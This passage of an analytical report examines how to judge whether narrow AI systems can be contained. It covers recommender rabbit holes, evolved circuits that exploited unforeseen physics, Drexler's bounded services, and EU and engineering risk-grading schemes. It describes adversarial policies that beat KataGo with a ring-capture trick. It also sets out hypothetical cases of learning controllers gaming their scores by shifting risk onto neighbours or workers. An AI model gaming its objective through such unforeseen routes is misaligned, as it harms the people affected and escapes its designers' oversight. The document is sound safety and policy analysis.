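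The Commission addressed the ranking itself on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them. TikTok can contest all of these preliminary findings. They mainly concern whether the company properly examined and reduced a risk, so even a final decision would not establish how many people the feed had harmed.

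### A criterion for diffuse harm

A regulator could screen for systems like this with a simple product:

total effect ≈ number of users × average lasting effect per user

Whether an effect lasts matters because one that fades by the next morning does not accumulate. Before any harm occurs, it is easy to find out how many people use a system, but harder to find out how it affects them. A large number of users could therefore trigger monitoring, and evidence of a lasting effect could trigger restrictions.

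Many harmless systems, such as spam filters and map apps, also reach large numbers of people, so reach alone is not enough to identify the risky ones. These systems differ from recommender systems partly because their users find out quickly if something is wrong. A driver sent on a bad route is late the same day, but a teenager may never learn whether a year of recommended videos did any damage. Monitoring matters most where users cannot judge the result for themselves.

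The Digital Services Act already uses reach in this way, applying its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). But the monitoring is flawed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which acknowledges that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. TikTok's main safeguard is software that spreads out similar videos among its permitted content. Yet its evidence that the remaining risk is "Medium" includes the number of rule-breaking videos it removed, which doesn't measure whether a user still receives a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

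Isola suggests measuring how often and for how long users receive sequences that are harmful because they repeat. A platform could also keep a random group of users on a different ranking for several years. If TikTok compared two groups, each with 1 per cent of its EU users, there would be 1.7 million people in each. If a tenth of them answered a wellbeing survey, the comparison could detect an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, the size that put 545,000 people below the threshold in the earlier example. However, people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and this design would miss effects on society as a whole. To look for those effects, a platform could introduce a new ranking in some countries before others, though countries differ in so many ways that only a fairly large effect would be detectable.

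The Meta settlement could also produce useful evidence if the court approves it. The two-hour limit would apply by default only to users under 18, so researchers could compare large numbers of people just below and just above that age, who should otherwise be much alike. They would need to allow for other changes at 18, such as leaving school, and the results would reveal little about 13-year-olds.

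## Whether superhuman skill widens what a narrow system can do

A recommender system only orders posts, but the experiment on X found that the order can change which accounts people follow. The system's nominal action space is the set of outputs its designers built it to produce, in this case the possible orderings. Its effective action space is everything it can cause by producing those outputs, including changes in whom people follow.

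Two systems can have the same nominal action space but very different effective ones. On each turn, a Go program chooses among 362 outputs: the 361 points of the board and a pass. Suppose a grid controller also chooses among 362 outputs, by setting a power station to a whole number of megawatts from 0 to 361. The Go program's output adds a stone to a board, while the controller's output changes the load on power lines, the voltage at other plants and perhaps the price of electricity.

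Skill changes how much of the effective action space a system can find, but it doesn't enlarge either space. A poor controller could in principle do by accident whatever a brilliant one can do with its 362 settings. Suppose an unforeseen effect requires ten particular settings in a row. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ sequences of ten settings, so a controller choosing at random would practically never produce it. But if its score rose a little with each correct setting, a search that varied one setting at a time would need at most 362 × 10 = 3,620 trials.

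### Rich domains

The argument that skill widens a system's reach owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his notion of a "rich" domain. According to the short note *rich domain*, a domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that:

1. its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and
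2. its known mechanics don't let people easily rule out that some event will happen or that some goal is achievable.

The note places real-world noughts and crosses further along its spectrum of examples than "logical" Go, meaning Go as a set of rules with no physical board. It does so although Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and a child can master noughts and crosses. Logical Go meets only the first condition. Nobody can search all its strategies, but the rules limit each turn to adding a stone, removing captured ones or passing. A real game of noughts and crosses involves two people, a table and a room, and no rulebook lists everything that can happen there.

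A companion note, *real is rich*, makes the same point about chess. Someone at a real board could tailor moves to the opponent's psychology, annoy the opponent or bribe them with candy. If most real domains are like this, a more skilful system will find more strategies that its designers never considered, and a list of its permitted outputs is weak evidence about what it will do. *rich domain* therefore advises caution about treating a domain as narrow.

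However, skill at a task is not enough by itself to let a system act outside that task. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a novice knows a powerful chess program won't reach out and upset the board. This would still be true if the program became a thousand times better at chess. Something besides skill must therefore make outside actions possible, and two experiments with electronic circuits help to identify it because both used a very simple search.

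### A circuit that used the physics of one chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) had a computer design a circuit to tell apart tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz. The circuit was to give a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire.

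A clock would have made the task easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The design method was a genetic algorithm, a form of trial and error loosely based on natural selection:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string described one way to set up the 100 cells.
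2. It loaded each design onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones in random order.
3. It scored the design by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones.
4. It kept the best design and produced 49 new ones by combining high-scoring strings and changing a few bits at random. Then it returned to step 2.

None of the first 50 designs could do the task. The best produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After about 4,100 rounds the output was clean, and Thompson stopped at 5,000. By then he had run 250,000 tests of five seconds each, about two weeks of testing, in a space of some 10⁵⁴² possible designs.

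Only 32 of the 100 cells in the final circuit affected its performance, and some of those had no connected path to the output. When Thompson fixed one of these unconnected cells at a constant value, the circuit worked much worse. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally treat the cells of such a chip as logic gates that are either on or off and affect one another only through the wires between them.

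The circuit had also come to depend on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10°C the chip had experienced during the experiment, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. A further 100 rounds restored perfect performance.

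### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell (2002), describes a stranger result. Paul Layzell had built a board on which software could connect ten transistors in almost any pattern. He used a genetic algorithm to look for a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but Layzell provided none.

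Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, and the search failed when Layzell rewarded only oscillation. He got it started by also rewarding a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to look like an oscillator's output. The circuits were acting as radio receivers, although the components did not include a radio and receiving signals was not part of the scoring. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open programmable switch provided the very high electrical resistance that this kind of receiver needs.

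The successful oscillators also had odd dependencies. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could shift the frequency by up to 30 per cent. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it.

Neither experiment used an intelligent or general system. The algorithms only copied, combined and altered strings of bits, and had no representation of radio or electromagnetism. The results are therefore quite strong evidence that a list of components and permitted settings doesn't determine how a system will do its task. A search can find physical ways of doing the task that nobody foresaw, simply because they raise the score.

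These circuits are weaker evidence about harm. They took in signals in unexpected ways but gained no new way to affect the outside world. Their output was still a voltage on one pin, so the consequence ceiling held. Thompson could let his algorithm try any design because no setting of the cells could damage the chip. The circuits' fragility is more worrying for containment, because a system can fail when someone unplugs something that nobody knew it relied on.

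### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that more optimisation can make a system safer. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task. Optimising any system for a task limits what else it can do. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program will never plan a route for a vehicle. Abilities that don't help with the task use up computing power and memory, so an optimiser that penalises that use will leave them out.

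He adds that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Inference can add to what the inputs state directly, but only within limits. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, illustrates both points. It learned by playing against itself on simulated boards, and by late 2022 this training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of work by one high-end graphics processor. Bribing an opponent with candy could not have changed the result of any of those games, so the training could not have favoured bribery, and more training of the same kind would not have provided any information about it.

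Drexler limits his argument to objectives that are bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalise resource use and effects outside the task. The argument depends heavily on these conditions. Layzell's task was also bounded, but his score rewarded any strong signal, and a radio was an easy way to get one. Optimisation removes abilities that don't help the score, but it doesn't prevent a system from raising the score in an unforeseen way.

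Penalising resource use can even favour such routes. Thompson thought that his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would have needed, partly because it drew on interactions that designers avoid. Rewarding the algorithm for using fewer cells would have made it more likely to keep those interactions. Penalising side effects would help more, but someone has to measure them first, and the formal penalties discussed earlier are hard to apply outside small simulations.

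Even so, Drexler's argument seems right about systems that learn in a sealed simulation. Bird and Layzell support it, arguing that a simulation practically can't produce a new kind of sensor because its programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the system. When they simulated one of the evolved oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, it did not oscillate. The model lacked whatever made the real circuit work, so no search inside that model could have discovered it.

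### Four conditions for widening

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different systems in mind. Their arguments and the two experiments together suggest that greater skill will lead a narrow system to unforeseen outside effects only if four conditions hold:

- **Real-world feedback.** Something in training or operation has to depend on what actually happens outside the program. Thompson's algorithm tested every design on a real chip.
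- **A goal that outside effects can serve.** The outside route has to improve the score. Radio signals improved Layzell's score, whereas nothing outside the board improves KataGo's.
- **A channel.** The outputs or inputs need a physical or human connection to the outside, such as a circuit-board track that acts as an aerial or a person who acts on advice.
- **Enough search.** The system has to try enough possibilities, and partial progress has to earn something. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score registered only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold.

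Skill directly affects only the last condition. If any of the other three is missing, even a much better search will find nothing outside the system's domain. The conditions are less reassuring for general-purpose agents, which may have learned of outside routes from their training data.

The conditions also don't cover harm that requires no search. The alarm program that failed in Ohio in 2003 had no skill. A grid controller can cause a blackout with a single wrong setting, and greater skill might well make such an error less likely.

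The table applies the conditions to three domains:

| Condition | Go | Warehouse routing | Grid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world feedback | None, if the program learns from simulated games | Some, if it learns from live operations | Strong, if it learns on a live grid |
| Goal that outside effects can serve | No | Yes, such as faster deliveries | Yes, such as lower costs |
| Channel | A screen, and a person who reads it | Robots and staff | Electricity, markets and everyone connected |
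| Enough search | Yes | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

Go doesn't meet the first two conditions, which supports Aguirre's placement of AlphaGo among the least problematic systems. A developer could change that by training a program on games against people and rewarding it whenever they resigned. The program might then learn to play moves that tire or annoy people, even with no concept of annoyance.

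Warehouse routing can meet all four. Suppose a company scores its software on how quickly robots deliver items to packing stations, and the software keeps adjusting to live results. It might learn to send most of the work to the fastest packers, who then hurry and get hurt. The software would be setting the pace of people's work, although its designers thought of it as moving robots. The harm is bounded, and a manager could notice it in the injury records. Software that learns only from recorded movements is less likely to learn to overload the fastest packers, since it never observes the results of its own commands.

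The grid is the richest domain of the three. A controller scored on the cost of running one region might learn to keep too little power in reserve, because electricity flows in from neighbouring regions whenever there is a shortfall. This would lower the region's costs and shift the risk to its neighbours. A more skilful controller could find subtler ways to do this, which engineers might understand no better than Thompson understood his unconnected cells.

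A utility could train the controller only in simulation and stop it from learning once in use. That would remove the first condition, except for whatever the simulator's designers had included. But the controller would also learn nothing about real features of the grid that the simulator left out, and would probably handle them badly. Limits on its actuators would help in either case, because they restrict the effective action space no matter how much of it the controller can find.

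### How weak players beat KataGo

Sealed training has another drawback, which appears even in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Like any other player, these adversaries could only place stones or pass, but the researchers let them consult a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games, but only against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. They then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

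The second adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it still lost 72 per cent of games. Yet the adversaries play so badly that amateurs beat them. The same strategy also beat several other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained a new adversary against each defended program. The last column gives the results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

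| Defence | Games lost to earlier adversaries | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring attack | None against the original | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 2.5%, with less search | 78% |

All three new adversaries used variants of the ring. People find the variants much alike and about equally easy to defend against. Another adversary exploited an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead.

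Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter positions that its own play avoids. If so, the ring attack succeeds and bribery is absent for the same reason: the training games contained no useful information about either. Drexler's argument implies that a system will be incompetent outside its training, and parts of its job may fall outside that training.

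Go programs are much stronger in ordinary play than this weakness suggests. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, with a two-stone head start and a rule that KataGo had to move within 20 seconds (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Observers had thought he would do well to win one game. A month later Ke Jie, a former champion who had lost all three of his games against AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, deliberately stupid moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

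The KataGo project announced its first official version with transformers on its website in July 2026 and began using them in its main training in August. The transformers are stronger and more efficient than the older networks. The results for the vision transformer suggest that switching to transformers may not by itself remove the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much larger transformer would.

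In Go, the most this weakness can do is lose a game. It would matter more where someone gains from finding the worst case, such as in a payment filter that thieves can test with small transfers. A warehouse router has no opponent looking for its blunders, so its average performance is a better guide, though an unusual day could still expose one. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go, which seems likely because Go has a short list of legal moves and rules that never change.

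One defence they suggest is to let a program keep updating itself while adversaries look for weaknesses. In Go this would be harmless. If a utility did the same with a grid controller, the controller might become harder to exploit, but it would also start to receive real-world feedback, which it did not get when it was trained in simulation.

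## Applying the criteria to five domains

Improving one property of a system can worsen another, as with the grid controller that keeps learning, so a regulator has to consider them together. One way is to go through six steps in order:

1. **Identify the function.** Write down what the system's outputs are and who or what acts on them. "Grid AI" is too vague, but "sets tomorrow's schedule for power stations" is specific enough.
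2. **Bound the loss.** Assume that alarms, software limits and other active safeguards fail, and estimate the worst outcome, including harm to outsiders.
3. **Trace the couplings.** List what else would change if the output were wrong, including dependent networks, shared data and rivals. If the system learns from live results, include effects it might discover.
4. **Compare time to harm with response time.** Allow for diagnosis as well as detection.
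5. **Measure authority and reversibility.** Find out how much the system can change in total before a person has to agree, and whether anyone can restore both the equipment and the people affected.
6. **Count the copies and the people reached.** Then repeat the second step for all of them together.

This procedure combines ideas from insurance, accident theory, process engineering and several other fields, and is not an established test. The closest published lists concern catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts such risks by seven features, including whether several AI agents interact and whether the harm reaches outsiders. It also cites earlier lists that cover speed, cascading and reversibility. None of these lists sets a pass mark for a narrow system such as a warehouse router.

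### How safety engineers grade hazards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, describes a method called a risk graph. For each hazard, an analyst assesses how often people are in the danger area, whether they could avoid the harm, how likely the event is without the safety system, and how bad the consequences would be, from a minor injury to many deaths. The answers give a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which determines how reliable the protection must be. Protection that a plant rarely needs may fail up to 1 in 10 times it is needed at level 1, and up to 1 in 10,000 times at level 4. For the worst combinations of answers, a single electronic safety system is not enough.

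The question about avoiding harm covers much of the fourth step, because the analyst considers how fast the danger develops and whether people would recognise it. But the graph has no separate entry for couplings or for the number of identical units.

Car engineers use three ratings under ISO 26262. Severity runs from 0 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means that drivers could rarely prevent the harm. If any rating is 0, the standard requires no special safety level. Otherwise its table amounts to a sum:

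severity + exposure + controllability = 7, 8, 9 or 10 → level A, B, C or D

A lower total requires only ordinary quality control. A fault that steers a car out of its lane at motorway speed could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which would put it in level D, the strictest.

Under the standard, engineers ignore how many vehicles carry the equipment when they rate exposure. That makes sense for designing one car, but it can mislead a regulator. Suppose a dangerous situation takes up 0.5 per cent of driving time, which counts as low exposure. If 100,000 cars with the same fault are being driven, about 500 are in that situation at any moment.

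### Whether a good score can offset a bad one

A sum lets a good rating make up for a bad one. Under ISO 26262, a potentially fatal fault in a rare situation (3 + 2 + 3) gets the same level as a fault that causes lighter injuries in an everyday one (1 + 4 + 3). This is a reasonable way to weigh probability against harm for a single car. For a power grid, a low probability could offset an intolerable loss, as it could in an average.

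The opposite rule, failing a system for one bad score, works no better. A Go program chooses its moves without anyone's approval, plays faster than a person could intervene and may run on millions of computers. In a tournament, it also can't take back a move. It would fail on control, speed, coupling and reversibility, even though the worst it can do is lose games.

Neither rule works, because the largest possible loss determines whether a system needs containing, while slack, time, limited authority and reversal are ways to contain it. A regulator should therefore first assess the largest loss across all copies combined, and ask for a barrier only if those affected could not tolerate that loss.

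The barrier also has to suit the harm. If a payment program can send money, a cancellation period is a suitable barrier because it lets staff stop a mistaken transfer. A program that can block wages needs a different barrier, since a worker's rent may fall due while staff investigate.

One barrier is probably not enough for the worst losses. A second barrier should rely on different data, equipment and people, so that a single cause is less likely to disable both.

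### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists uses instead of scoring them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* gives the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

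The main duties for these systems have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The list covers the five test domains unevenly. It includes safety components for electricity supply, but its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection, and the Act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military use. AI safety components in machinery such as warehouse robots will mostly come under machinery law, and the Commission has to add matching requirements to that law.

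For electricity, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page counts a program as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns. The page does not count a program that forecasts demand as high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions.

The distinction is sensible, but some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The same page excludes a program that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, but that description could also fit the high-risk program. It also excludes software that warns of impending outages, partly because a false warning would not create an outage. That reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which helped cause the 2003 blackout in North America.

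Another excluded program forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that errors in the forecasts could mislead companies and affect grid stability, but finds no direct link to the potential harm. Requiring a direct link keeps the list manageable, since many weather forecasts might otherwise qualify. In a tightly coupled network, though, an indirect effect can be as serious as a direct one.

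The July regulation came after these draft examples and may change some of the answers. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A regulator therefore has grounds to ask what happens if a program fails, as well as what it is for.

Whether a system counts as high-risk critical infrastructure also depends on its operator, which must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same program could be high-risk at one utility and not at another. This rule roughly accounts for the size of the loss, but it could miss many small utilities that all run the same faulty program.

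### Idaho National Laboratory's ranking of AI in utilities

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), separates high-consequence uses of AI in the electricity industry from low-consequence ones. Autonomous protection, in which software disconnects equipment by itself, is high-consequence and may need a fallback and manual control. Energy reports for customers are low-consequence and can tolerate more automation.

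The paper considers eleven applications and ten ways of attacking a machine-learning system, such as feeding it false inputs or corrupting its training data. It judges the results by nine criteria:

- the size and length of any outage
- safety, up to loss of life
- damage to operating equipment
- privacy
- loss of critical data
- cost, up to the bankruptcy of the utility
- standard measures of grid reliability
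- reputation and customer satisfaction
- how hard it becomes to understand what the system is doing

Stewart and colleagues also ask what happens if the AI is unavailable, inaccurate or too slow. An inaccurate fault locator, for example, may send a crew to dig in the wrong place. Software that detects fallen power lines must work quickly to prevent wildfires, while planning software can be slower.

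They then rate the consequences of going without AI. The table combines their two sets of examples:

| Use | What an attack could do | Consequence if someone compromises the AI | Consequence of going without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | False sensor readings cause early or missed repairs | Lowest | Low |
| Model validation and shared data | Mislabelled data leads staff to accept a bad model | Moderate | No rating given |
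| Fault location | False signals hide the fault and delay repairs | Moderate to high | High, for fault detection in general |
| Outage management | False outage reports send crews to the wrong areas | Not among the worked examples | Moderate |
| Autonomous grid control | False frequency data makes the software split the grid | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous grid control thus has the most serious consequences if it fails, but the harm from not using it is only moderate. The case for fault location is stronger because slow repairs and undetected hazards are also dangerous.

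These ratings are the laboratory's judgements, and the paper gives no formula for combining the nine criteria into one rating. They concern attacks, although a broken sensor can produce the same false reading as an attacker. Stewart and colleagues warn that a use rated moderate at one utility could deserve a high rating at another.

Some of their practical advice fits slow functions better than fast ones. They want a person to supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker, but the Iberian blackout spread too quickly for operators to intervene. They also suggest first running AI alongside staff, then letting it recommend actions, and finally automating specific functions once it meets a clear standard, such as being right 99 per cent of the time. If the AI makes 100 recommendations a day, that standard still allows an average of one daily mistake.

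### Ratings for eight functions

The next table applies the six steps to the five domains, with two functions each for grids, payments and weapons. "Conditional" means the function is containable if its owner keeps a particular barrier in place.

| Function | Largest loss | Spread | Time for people to step in | Authority | Reversal | Reach | Containable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing Go moves | A game | None | Not needed | Full, on the board | None in a tournament | Many copies | Yes |
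| Warehouse routing | A building, injuries | Little between sites | Seconds for a collision, hours for delays | Moves robots | Orders yes, injuries no | Up to hundreds of sites | Conditional |
| Grid: load forecasting | A regional blackout | Through schedules | Usually hours | Advises | Until the power is needed | A region | Conditional |
| Grid: protection | A regional blackout, deaths | Fast | Almost none | Disconnects equipment | Equipment yes, deaths no | Many devices | No |
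| Payments: fraud scoring | Blocked wages, stolen money | Little | Hours or days | Holds payments | Mostly | Millions of customers | Conditional |
| Payments: settlement | Banks across a currency area short of cash | Through missed payments | Hours | Moves money | Only with the recipient or a court | A whole currency area | No |
| Weapons: logistics | Troops without vital supplies | Some | Usually days | Plans | Usually, before delivery | One force | Conditional |
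| Weapons: target engagement | Deaths, a wider war | Through the enemy's response | Seconds or minutes | Fires, or advises a hurried crew | None | One battery to a whole force | No |

The reasons for the overall ratings are as follows:

- **Go moves:** However many copies make the same mistake, they only lose games.
- **Warehouse routing:** The Ocado fires each stopped at one site, but a shared model such as Amazon's DeepFleet would need a local fallback, and the building should hold nothing that could kill its neighbours.
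- **Load forecasting:** Dispatchers can usually correct a bad forecast before the power is needed, provided they keep enough in reserve and have a second source of information.
- **Grid protection:** The software has to act before anyone can check it, and each disconnection changes conditions for the rest of the grid.
- **Fraud scoring:** Staff can release a payment that the software wrongly held, but staged updates and spare staff are necessary because one bad update could hold thousands.
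- **Settlement:** Other banks need the money the same day and settled transfers are normally final, so keeping a long failure local may take a loan from the central bank.
- **Military logistics:** Planners can usually correct a bad order in time, but troops in combat need their own stocks in case they cannot.
- **Target engagement:** A crew may have too little time to check the target, as in the Patriot shootdowns, and nobody can undo a death.

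The two functions within each of the last three domains get different ratings. A law that treated all grid software alike would either burden forecasting needlessly or regulate protection too lightly. The function is therefore a better unit than the domain. The Idaho ranking and the Commission's examples support this, since both separate uses within a single industry.

A regulator should rate each function together with whatever acts on its output and the place where it operates, because systems with the same name can carry different risks. If a utility lets its load forecast start and stop power stations automatically, the forecast is effectively a controller. "Target engagement" covers both a short-range gun that defends one base and a drone that searches for targets across a country, and the gun is much easier to contain.

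### Couplings that change after approval

A rating describes a system and its surroundings on the day it is made. A utility could get approval for a forecasting system that only advises dispatchers, and the dispatchers could gradually stop checking its forecasts. Other organisations can also change the surroundings. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that grid operators' decisions can conflict if some use AI and others do not.

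The number of copies may also grow. Itron, which makes electricity meters, is adding AI hardware to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. One device that shifts a kilowatt of demand at the wrong moment does no noticeable harm. If a million devices did so at once, they would shift 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

EU law deals with only part of this problem. Under the July regulation, the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A company that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the same model afterwards, and hundreds of utilities might adopt it without any change to its design.

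An approval could instead record the couplings, authority and number of copies that the assessor assumed, and lapse if any of them changed materially. Stewart and colleagues suggest retraining or rechecking models perhaps every year, or after major changes to the grid. Such reviews cost money. They also cannot reveal a rival's secret changes, so trading programs and weapons also need fixed limits, such as a cap on funds or ammunition.

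### Where the developer draws the boundary

A developer could also divide a risky system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a company sells an electric utility one program that forecasts demand, another that recommends switch settings, and a short script that applies those settings. The first two only provide advice and the third contains no AI, but together they control the grid.

The EU's rules leave some room for this. The July regulation lets the provider determine a system's intended purpose. A provider can also decide that a listed use qualifies for an exemption, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain. The provider then has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These powers should deter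 obvious evasion, but only if an authority examines the system.

A better approach is to start from the possible harm and work backwards. The assessor would follow the chain of software until they reached something independent that could stop the error, such as a physical limit or a person with enough time and information to reject it. Everything between that barrier and the harm, including all three programs in the example, would count as one system, whoever made the parts.

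The utility can trace this chain better than the developer can, because it knows what it has connected. But it also benefits from a low rating, so an outside assessor should check the result if the possible loss is large. People will still disagree about whether a hurried operator counts as a barrier, but they could argue from evidence, such as how often operators catch errors planted in a test.

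### Automation that saves lives

Strict scoring could also do harm if regulators banned every system that failed the criteria. Such a ban could have included the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which has saved pilots' lives. Less dramatic systems have benefits too. According to Stewart and colleagues, an AI system at the utility Entergy Louisiana has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost power, or about 90 minutes per outage.

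A "no" in the table should therefore lead to a comparison with the alternative, not straight to a ban. Suppose operators fail to stop a dangerous rise in pressure in 1 emergency out of 10, and an automatic valve fails in 1 out of 100. The valve acts without approval and too fast for anyone to correct it, but it prevents nine out of ten of the accidents that would otherwise happen. A regulator who rejected it for its authority and speed alone would make the plant more dangerous.

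Autonomous grid control has to be compared with the automatic protection grids already have. Relays disconnect equipment in a fraction of a second without any AI, but when Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of going without autonomous grid control, they describe people struggling to manage a complex grid unaided. To justify AI protection, a utility would have to show that it works better than those relays, or than a cheaper improvement to them.

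If it does, the utility may be able to get much of the benefit without giving the AI full control. Stewart and colleagues describe hybrid designs in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. Engineers can test the check more thoroughly than the network, but the check still depends on an accurate model of the grid and must finish before the damage begins.
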